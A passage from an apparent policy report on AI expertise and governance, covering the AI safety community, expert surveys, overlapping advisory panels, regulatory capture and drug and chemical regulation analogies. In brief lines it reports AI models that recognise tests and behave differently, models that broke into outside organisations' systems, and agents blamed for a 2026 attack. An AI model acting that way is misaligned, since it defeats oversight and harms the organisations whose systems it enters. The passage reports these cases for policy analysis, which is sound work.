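In Haas's definition, members of an epistemic community share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. AI researchers as a whole share methods and much technical knowledge but have no common purpose, so in his terms they are a profession. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), however, concluded from researchers' campaigns over military AI, ethics, safety and the decisions of company managers that they met Cross's conditions for influence. Those conditions include having a more cohesive coalition than their competitors,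 and there is little of that cohesion among AI researchers now.

### The AI safety community

A smaller group, people worried about AI catastrophes, comes closer to Haas's definition. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued in 2024 that this group had formed an "AI safety epistemic community". In their abstract, they trace its ideas to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) and the study of threats to humanity's existence. They examined the community's web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

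They illustrate recruitment with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums and decides to spend her career on AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. She gets her ideas, career advice and many of her colleagues from the same network.

Money helped the network grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of its projects through a grant fund, which closed after his exchange went bankrupt. The network survived, and its members continue to bring its ideas to governments through their jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

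Newer accounts describe further growth and continued dependence on a few donors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, the main funder of the Horizon fellows in Washington, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Applications to MATS, which trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. The community also has old ties to AI developers. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of one of the first institutes to study AI risk, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, his institute's lead donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

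Ahmed and her colleagues used a looser definition than Haas did. It required shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, but not agreement about causes or policy, and members disagree a good deal about both. The estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) include 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who moved to CAISI, and more than 95 per cent for Yudkowsky. Some members join AI companies to make their models safer, while others want those companies to stop.

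The community's fears long predate its donors, so it would also be a mistake to dismiss those fears because of who pays for its work. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people.

A more serious worry is how the community checks its claims. Much of its research appears first on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a web forum, without peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field. But outside reviewers might notice mistakes that colleagues with the same fears would miss. Some critics compare studies of "scheming", where AI models secretly pursue their own goals, to ape-language research fifty years ago, when scientists read too much into what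 they saw.

Ahmed and her colleagues observed that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, but they set no minimum standard for its research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes such a standard, which would require researchers to document and publish enough of their work for outsiders to challenge it.

### Present harms and doubts about catastrophe

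Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, and they tend to explain failures differently from safety researchers. Suppose a company's software rejects qualified women who apply for engineering jobs. A safety researcher would typically ask whether the developers had trained it towards the wrong goal, and would recommend better training and testing. An ethics researcher would ask why the company's past hiring was biased and who chose to train the software on those hiring records. She might recommend outside audits and a right of appeal, or tell the company not to use such software at all.

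Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already harms. Some engineers reply that they can't turn a general call for justice into instructions for building a model.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics research in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. It found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the two.

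Those figures probably exaggerate the split. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keyword and found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had worked on both safety and ethics. Their overall figure of 83 per cent is also higher than the rate for either safety researchers (73.5 per cent) or ethics researchers (68.2 per cent), apparently because of how the calculation treats authors who worked on both. However, they left out preprints, where much safety research appears, so they could have missed some of the separation.

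Other experts doubt that a catastrophe is likely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, is more dismissive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his estimate of the chance of doom as less than 0.01 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Bengio and 10 to 20 per cent for Hinton. Its figures come from Wikipedia and a campaign group, and the scientists may define doom differently, but different definitions are unlikely to explain a two-thousandfold gap between LeCun and Bengio.

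Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI developers try to protect themselves from regulation by talking about future dangers, whereas tobacco companies did so by calling for more research. That may be true of some developers, but it doesn't explain why academics with no stake in these companies also fear these dangers.

New facts may not quickly settle the argument about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classified the claims people make when arguing about it. In arguments about existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up 29 per cent of the premises but 40 per cent of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11 per cent of the premises and 26 per cent of the root disagreements. Factual claims made up 39 per cent of the premises but 19 per cent of the root disagreements. This suggests that the two sides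 often accept the same facts but disagree about what will follow from them.

| Haas's element | AI researchers as a whole | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Disagree about which harms matter most | Mostly put the prevention of catastrophe first |
| Causal beliefs | Disagree about whether more capable systems will escape control | Mostly think it possible, but differ widely on how likely it is |
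| Tests of validity | Peer review and common benchmarks | Experiments, forecasts and debate on forums, which many outsiders distrust |
| Policy aim | None | Reduce extreme risks, without agreement on how |

The safety community therefore only partly fits Haas's definition. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, argues that it has many of the features of an epistemic community, but that competition between the United States and China kept it from gaining lasting influence in either country between 2015 and 2024. If he is right, greater unity would not have helped it much. The community's divisions are another possible explanation, because officials can more easily ignore a group that can't agree on what it wants.

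### The same people on several panels

A government could learn about these disagreements by appointing advisers from every side, but the main advisory bodies share some members. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's Scientific Panel and chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice.

At least three other people have worked on both the Safety Report and the code. Daniel Privitera and Rishi Bommasani helped write the report's first edition and were vice-chairs for the code. Marietje Schaake, whom the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a senior adviser, chaired another of the code's working groups. So at least four of the code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs have also helped write the report or been senior advisers to it.

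This overlap could be useful, because someone who works on both texts can keep their definitions consistent and warn one group about the other's mistakes. The overlap may also reflect a shortage of candidates, since there are few people who understand frontier models, don't work for a developer, and have time for unpaid or poorly paid public work.

When two expert panels agree, governments may mistake repetition for independent confirmation. Suppose that any one panel has a 1 in 10 chance of endorsing a false claim. Two panels that reach their conclusions independently would both endorse it only 1 time in 100. If the same few people persuade both panels, the chance that both endorse it could be close to 1 in 10.

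The panels may hear more than one view despite the overlap. Besides Hinton, the Safety Report's senior advisers include Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects it to bring only modest economic gains. But the writers don't have to accept the sceptics' objections, and we could learn how often they did only by comparing the drafts with the advisers' comments.

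### What surveys of experts show

Surveys can reach more people than any panel, but their results depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked, as four recent surveys show.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked roughly half of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered almost the same question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European specialists about AI policy in 2024.

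| Survey | Who answered | What they were estimating or choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | Chance of extinction or permanent loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard event | Audience members, before the event | Almost the same | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts from several fields and countries | Chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks by 2030, without new safeguards | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
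| Ojanen and colleagues | 22 European specialists in the first round | Main risks to democratic societies | Concentrated power 55%, disinformation 46%, discrimination 41% |

The Harvard median is about ten times that of the AI researchers. People who go to an event about existential risk are probably already more worried than average. That may not explain the whole gap, because the Harvard survey also took place more than two years later, worded the question slightly differently, and offered ranges instead of a blank space.

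Differences in who replies can also distort a survey that invites a balanced list of experts. Suppose 20 of 100 invited experts fear a catastrophe, and 30 per cent of them reply but only 10 per cent of the others do. Six worried experts and eight others will answer, so the survey will report that 43 per cent are worried when the true figure is 20. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, and only 22 answered the first round, two of them from industry, so each person moved a result by about 4.5 percentage points. Several respondents said they worried more about near-term harms than about extinction, but people with the opposite view may have been less interested in a survey about European regulation.

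The figures from Saeri and colleagues look more alarming than Grace's, partly because their definition of catastrophe is broader. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it included more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The five risks with the greatest expected harm were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information, which include concerns of both safety and ethics researchers.

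The individual estimates are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The experts may have been that pessimistic, or they may have thought that several risks would lead to the same disaster. They may also have overestimated the risks because they considered each one separately.

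Experts can give very different forecasts when similar questions are worded differently. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, experts gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and an even chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116, 69 years later. An official's idea of how long she had to prepare would depend heavily on which forecast she saw.

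Reports of surveys can also misstate the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP, a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters who answer questions about AI every month. In one earlier survey, panelists predicted what share of their fellow panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23 per cent. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first presented this predicted share as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a critic complained.

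### Public statements

Experts who don't want to wait for a panel or a survey can appeal to the public. In March 2023 Bengio and others signed an open letter calling on developers to pause work on the most powerful models for six months, but no government ordered a pause. That May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This statement was easier to sign because it proposed no specific action. Its signatories included Bengio, the heads of leading AI companies, and Hinton, who had just left Google and had not signed the earlier letter.

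Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the scientists' warning when he proposed steps towards global AI governance. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that he presented the warning as the shared view of experts and overlooked their deep divisions. In early June, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the UK would host the summit that later commissioned the Safety Report.

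This is good evidence that Guterres took up the statement, and it may have made both men act sooner. But by then ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject, and many people were calling for international talks.

More specific demands have had less success. At the UN in September 2025, Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the UN panel, presented a call for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines, and the Bridgetown summit had produced only an appeal for talks.

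Another warning came in September 2026, when 22 authors published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research rapidly improve their successors. Governments acted on AI that autumn, but the Hugging Face breach had given them other reasons to act. Their actions also don't closely match the paper's subject. The American-Chinese incident channel and the Bridgetown proposals deal with reporting and checking dangerous systems, but don't limit how much research developers may automate. If governments later adopt such a limit, there will be more reason to credit the paper.

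### How much proof does policy need?

Governments must decide whether to act even when they know experts disagree. In July 2025 Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 18 other researchers argued in *Science* that AI policy should rest on credible evidence. They pointed out that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials, they noted, usually want clinical trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theoretical models. They also wanted officials to ask how much danger AI adds beyond that posed by existing tools such as search engines.

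The *Science* article separates harms with good evidence, such as scams, bias and sexual images made without consent, from risks with only partial evidence, such as biological attacks and loss of control. For these risks, it recommends policies that produce more evidence, much as the California panel did in June.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had criticised earlier calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), arguing that regulators who demand too much proof will neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had delayed regulation by asking for more evidence, and AI companies could do the same. The UN panel has also warned that proof of some dangers may come too late for governments to prevent them.

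The two sides agree more than they seem to. Bommasani, Li and their co-authors acknowledge that governments have used "evidence-based policy" as an excuse for inaction, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also want rules that help researchers gather evidence. They disagree more about what a government should do while the evidence is still weak.

The answer should depend on which policy the government is considering. Suppose a serious AI-assisted cyberattack would cost €10 billion, and compulsory testing would cost €20 million a year and halve the chance of such an attack. Testing is worthwhile if the yearly chance of an attack without it is above 0.4 per cent, because half of 0.4 per cent of €10 billion is €20 million. A ban on new models that also halved the chance but cost €2 billion a year would be worthwhile only if the chance without it was above 40 per cent.

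An expert who puts the chance at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 20 per cent should therefore both support testing and oppose the ban. Their disagreement would matter only for measures with a threshold between their estimates. An expert who puts the chance at 0.01 per cent, however, would reject even testing. The calculation is much less useful for extinction, because nobody can put a sensible price on it.

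### A consensus process at NeurIPS

Researchers could look for that kind of agreement more systematically. Bommasani distinguishes producing evidence, reviewing it and forming a consensus about it. Universities and companies produce evidence, and the Safety Report reviews it. When he wrote his proposal, before the UN panel existed, he knew of no established process for reaching consensus on AI policy. He wants NeurIPS to provide one because it is the leading AI conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024.

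He proposes three inexpensive trials. A standing group could work on disputed questions throughout the year and report at the NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS could also invite papers that survey researchers' opinions or compare conflicting results. Finally, it could hold debates on its main programme and survey researchers before and after the conference.

Bommasani would start with narrow technical questions. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but researchers haven't agreed on which evaluations qualify. They also disagree about whether regulators should use training computation to decide which models a law covers.

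He expects some researchers to object that policy is outside the conference's scope, and others that the field is too divided. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before they built a consensus through the IPCC. People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this point, since it records agreement among researchers from many countries on what to study.

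Industry influence is a harder problem. NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, and many of their employees attend. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest could deal with this, as they do in peer review. But reviewers usually judge one paper at a time, while a consensus on thresholds could affect every large developer at once. A survey of attendees would also miss some of the people who disagree most, because many ethics researchers prefer to publish at their own conferences and many safety researchers don't publish at conferences at all.

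A search for consensus can also hide extreme possibilities. Critics have said that the IPCC focused on expected outcomes because its authors could agree on them. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS could avoid this problem by publishing every answer to its surveys, along with the respondents' fields and employers. A minister choosing between testing and a ban could then see how many experts fell on each side of the threshold for her decision.

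## What changes when companies hold most of the knowledge?

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that governments want to regulate. The ozone scientists had less of this problem because they could measure the stratosphere without DuPont's permission. A university researcher can't examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets her.

### Models, computers and researchers

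Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from a Stanford University institute, covers 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them without a university partner, and universities built one without a company. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research organisation Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation, so the list is not a complete count. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more models from both leading countries, but in both reports a little over half the models came from the United States and about a third from China.

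Computing power is even more concentrated. The UN panel's report puts 75 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest known AI computer clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These figures measure capacity by location, not by who controls it, and include public computers. But few universities can afford to train a large model, so their researchers usually can't repeat a company's training run to learn why its model behaves as it does.

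Companies also pay far more than universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. Among company scientists who publish, the best-paid 1 per cent now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. According to the paper's summary, researchers who left universities for companies wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year and filed 530 per cent more patents. Patents are public, but a company has no reason to patent a discovery that its safeguards fail.

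Recent graduates are a partial exception. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that all the growth went to academia. Companies still hired 62.75 per cent of the new PhDs in 2024, down from 77 per cent in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026). Because there were more graduates in 2024, companies hired about the same number in both years.

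Universities also still produce most of the published science. Academics wrote 68.1 per cent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5 per cent for companies, and the number of company papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies may be publishing less of what they know, though academics may also be writing better papers. Stanford HAI's other figures fit the first explanation. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data volume of several of their largest models.

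### What happens to Haas's chain

Haas's chain starts with uncertainty among officials. In AI, a company often learns of a danger first and decides when to tell officials. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that companies largely design the tests used to evaluate them. Officials may therefore seek advice about the wrong risks. For example, if a developer publishes forty pages on biological weapons and two paragraphs on loss of control, a minister's staff will probably ask scientists about biological weapons.

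Companies don't know everything about their own systems either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack, the company found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, that its own agents were probably responsible.

The interpretation step changes too, because outside experts may be unable to check what companies tell policymakers. Suppose a company engineer tells a minister that a proposed safety test would delay each new model by six months. An outside scientist may suspect that six weeks would be enough, but she can't show it without the model and the company's testing tools. The minister may then drop the proposal without knowing whether the engineer's honest estimate was right. Asking a rival company would help if it already ran such a test and wanted its competitors to face the same delay, but it would help less if every developer wanted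 to avoid the test.

At the last step, institutionalisation, the pay gap makes it hard for governments to recruit experts and harder to keep them. Many recruits have worked for a developer, as the head of AI safety at the EU's AI Office did. That experience may affect which tests they regard as normal, though it doesn't make them loyal to a former employer.

Companies can also create the practices that laws later require. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy for managing the risks of more capable models, and other developers wrote similar ones. California's SB 53 later made such policies a legal requirement, which makes it harder for those companies to abandon them. But the companies still write the policies, so they choose most of the limits they must follow.

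### What 17 experts said about company influence

These changes give companies an advantage, but that is not in itself regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interest at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of capture in AI policy, counts a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through a particular mechanism. This definition excludes failed lobbying and bad laws that companies had no part in.

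In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, one of them with a group. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, six people from American advocacy groups, think tanks and foundations, and four from European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most.

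In 15 of the 17 interviews, interviewees named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. One example was the argument that the United States must avoid regulation to beat China. The former congressional staffer described a subtler method, in which companies move the discussion into technical detail. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily.

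Advocacy, or direct contact with policymakers, came up in 13 interviews. It includes private meetings, dinners and briefings. One expert said politicians feel that refusing to meet a lobbyist would be a snub. According to advocacy groups' counts cited by Wei and colleagues, industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year.

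In ten interviews, people mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers who go on to advise governments. A company may pay for a laboratory, lend it computers, or invite professors who already share its views to join an advisory board. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at a conference, all critics of corporate influence, how many had ever had ties to Google's DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

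Nine mentioned information management, which means choosing what to reveal. For instance, OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Companies can also publicise their most appealing uses of AI to suggest that regulation is unnecessary.

The status of company leaders came up in seven interviews, and companies' influence over the media also came up in seven. One interviewee thought politicians liked to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Others pointed to sponsored articles and to events that companies hold with news outlets, though two people said journalists can also be very hostile to technology companies.

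Most interviewees worried that AI companies would get weak rules or none, though most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Critics often accuse large AI companies of seeking strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, but only three interviewees discussed rules as a way to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this applied to AI.

Interviews are a good way to learn how influence works, because much of it happens in private and leaves no record. They can't show how common each mechanism is, and a difference of two interviews is far too small to rank agenda-setting above advocacy. The choice of interviewees also matters, because people at advocacy groups compete with company lobbyists and may overestimate the lobbyists' success. Company staff could have described failures that nobody else saw. Showing interviewees a list of mechanisms may also have prompted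 them to mention some they would not have thought of.

The study's evidence is weakest on outcomes. Interviewees described attempts to weaken the EU AI Act, for example by raising the computing threshold above which a model faces stricter rules. To show that an attempt succeeded, a researcher would need process-tracing evidence, such as a draft that changed after a meeting. To call the result capture, they would also have to show that it harmed the public. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they heard 14 different goals, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm. Someone who cares most about safety could therefore see capture in a weak rule that someone who cares most about innovation considers good policy.

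### Later studies of capture

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The two most common groups were claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" and breaches or contested readings of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

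This is useful evidence of what companies and their allies argue in public. It is weaker evidence of capture in Wei and colleagues' sense, because a company can argue that a rule would stifle innovation and still lose. The claim may also be true of some rules. The choice of events also affects the evidence, since journalists covering a negotiation or a summit look for conflict and lobbying.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the more specific fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. US agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule. The researchers collected comments from 40 federal consultations on AI, removed very short ones and mass mailings, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

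Businesses offered less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that companies gain control through public comments alone. This agrees with the 2024 interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload.

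But counting citations may miss the evidence that gives companies their advantage. If a developer writes in a public comment that its own tests found no danger, and cites nothing, the comment will appear to contain little evidence. An official may still give the claim more weight than ten academic papers because nobody else has run the tests. Companies can also bypass the public process and speak to officials privately.

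The same paper describes a study by Love that helps distinguish uptake from influence. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, apparently to protect their rules in court. An agency may therefore cite a company's comments repeatedly without making the changes the company wanted.

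### Does company money change what researchers conclude?

Companies also pay for research outside their own laboratories. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers grew in number and citation impact. They were more insular than unfunded papers and tended to cite recent work.

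None of this shows that money changed anyone's findings. Companies may fund researchers who were already successful, and funding pays for computers that allow better experiments. The data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they miss the period when companies had the most to gain from favorable research.

Medical researchers have tested more directly whether industry ties affect conclusions. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero studied 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the others. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined the results of 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. The conclusions of studies sponsored by manufacturers favoured the product about a third more often than those of other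 studies, and standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test in AI. A researcher could do so by collecting papers on the same question, such as whether a certain safeguard works, and comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded authors. But companies often control access to the models, so there may be few unfunded papers to compare.

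Funding can also make one side of a debate look larger without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 50 researchers think regulation is premature and 50 think it is urgent, and each writes two papers a year. A company then gives grants to 20 of the first group, who use the money to write four papers each. The first group now writes 140 papers and the second 100, so an official who counts papers will conclude that 58 per cent of experts think regulation is premature. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought companies worked this way, by supporting people who already agreed with them. Foundations that fund research on AI catastrophes can have the same effect in the opposite direction.

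### Chief executives as expert advisers

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council in person and warned it about the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. Few people could tell the Council more about the newest models, but the value of both men's companies depended on how governments responded.

Tran and colleagues distinguish an "issue advocate," who offers evidence that narrows the choice to a preferred policy, from an "honest broker," who tries to widen the range of options. A chief executive can be a useful witness and still be an issue advocate when he recommends a rule.

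A company's statement is also more believable if the company would be unlikely to make it were it false. A company has almost no reason to invent a break-in by its own models, so when Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, governments could safely believe that at least those three cases had happened. A company might claim that its safeguards work whether or not they do. A general warning about AI falls between these two. It is more believable because it could lead to costly regulation, but it also advertises a powerful product and can help a company win a say in the rules. The Council therefore had good reason to take the warning seriously, but less reason to rely on the two men for the remedy.

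Six days later, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The companies were advising on the problem while negotiating their own obligations. They probably knew better than most officials what an auditor would need to see.

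Whether the accord counts as capture depends on what would have happened without it. Axios reported that Trump had said earlier that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If the alternative was no federal commitment, the accord was a small gain for the public. The case for capture would be much stronger if a binding bill had been close to passing and had lost support because the accord seemed to make it unnecessary. Votes and drafts from Congress, or notes of the talks between the White House and the companies, could show whether this happened.

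### The case for listening to companies

A government that refused to hear from developers would make worse rules. It could require a test that measures nothing useful, or miss a danger that engineers in the field know well. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A former congressional staffer in their study described a hearing at which former officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, explained how to prevent cybercrime. Some of what they said served the company, but some was helpful and would have been lost if they had been excluded.

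Companies have also acted against what looks like their immediate interest. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026 that embarrassed them and attracted investigations. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. This support doesn't prove that the companies are acting in the public interest, since a national law could replace stricter state laws, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation less in private than in public. But it makes it hard to maintain that the industry opposes all regulation, and legislators can hold a company to its public request for a binding rule.

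Groups outside the AI industry also have a stake in regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, media companies and health-care businesses, among others, and that they would put pressure on a central regulator. They might seek rules that protect their jobs rather than the public. Assessing the risk of capture therefore means asking who benefits from strict rules as well as weak ones.

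*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to regulatory capture, which is more likely where technology changes fast, resources are concentrated and industry knows much more than the regulator. AI has all three features. But industry can also have influence where there is no law, because companies may have worked to prevent one, which most of the experts interviewed in 2024 feared. The argument better supports giving regulators their own information than having no regulators.

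### Medicines and chemicals

Drug regulators also rely on companies for data, since manufacturers pay for most of the trials of their own products. But a company has to submit the results and can't sell the drug until the regulator is satisfied. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an application to sell thalidomide, which was already popular in Europe. She thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. She did not have to prove the drug was harmful, which she could not have done at the time. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

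Compulsory submission also shows regulators what companies leave out of the journals. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published record. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and all but one of these appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or doubtful, and of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51 per cent.

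An official who reads only what AI developers publish is in the same position as that doctor. The developers' published results may be much more representative than those of the antidepressant trials, but no regulator holds a complete set to check them against.

In US chemical regulation, companies had the data and the regulator had to justify ordering tests. Under a 1976 law, the Environmental Protection Agency could order tests of a chemical already on the market only after finding that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. The agency often needed the tests to make that finding. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when it began its reviews, and over the next three decades it required tests of about 200. In 2007, the European Union shifted the burden of providing data to companies under the slogan "no data, no market". In 2016, Congress made it easier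 for the US agency to order tests.

| Product | What the company must provide | What happens if evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines in the United States | Full reports of its trials, favourable or not | It may not sell the drug |
| Chemicals in the EU since 2007 | A registration file, for a tonne or more a year | It may not sell the chemical |
| Existing chemicals in the United States, 1976 to 2016 | New tests, but only after the regulator had found a possible risk or wide exposure | It could go on selling |
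| Frontier models in the EU | Documents on the model and its risks, some only on request | It may release the model, and the Commission can act afterwards |
| Frontier models in California | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports | It may release the model, and the state can seek a penalty |

The rules for frontier AI fall between the two approaches to regulating chemicals. Developers have to disclose more than American chemical companies did, but they do not need a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

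A rule of "no data, no market" would be harder to apply to AI than to drugs. Drug regulators know what makes a good trial, and an approved pill keeps the same ingredients. AI researchers have not agreed on which tests show that a model is safe, and a developer can change a model or connect it to new tools after release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warns that some models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Compulsory submission would stop a developer from hiding a bad result, but it would not make the tests more reliable. It might also lead companies to avoid tests that could produce bad results, unless the law specified which tests they had to run.

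It also does not free a regulator from industry. Companies' fees pay for nearly half of the FDA's budget, and critics have long argued that this makes the agency too eager to approve drugs. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts about aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The experts saw the trial results, and none of the 11 who voted accepted the one favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it the following June, and three committee members resigned. The committee had not changed the decision, but the results and the vote were public, so other doctors could judge the evidence for themselves, and several large American hospitals declined to give the drug to their patients.

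## Can independent evaluators and company employees supply what governments lack?

Officials depend mostly on developers' own accounts of unreleased models. Independent evaluators can sometimes check those accounts by testing a developer's models or investigating its incidents. The best known is METR, the American nonprofit that also measures the length of tasks AI can complete. A developer's employees see far more than any evaluator, but they risk more by talking.

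### What an evaluator needs

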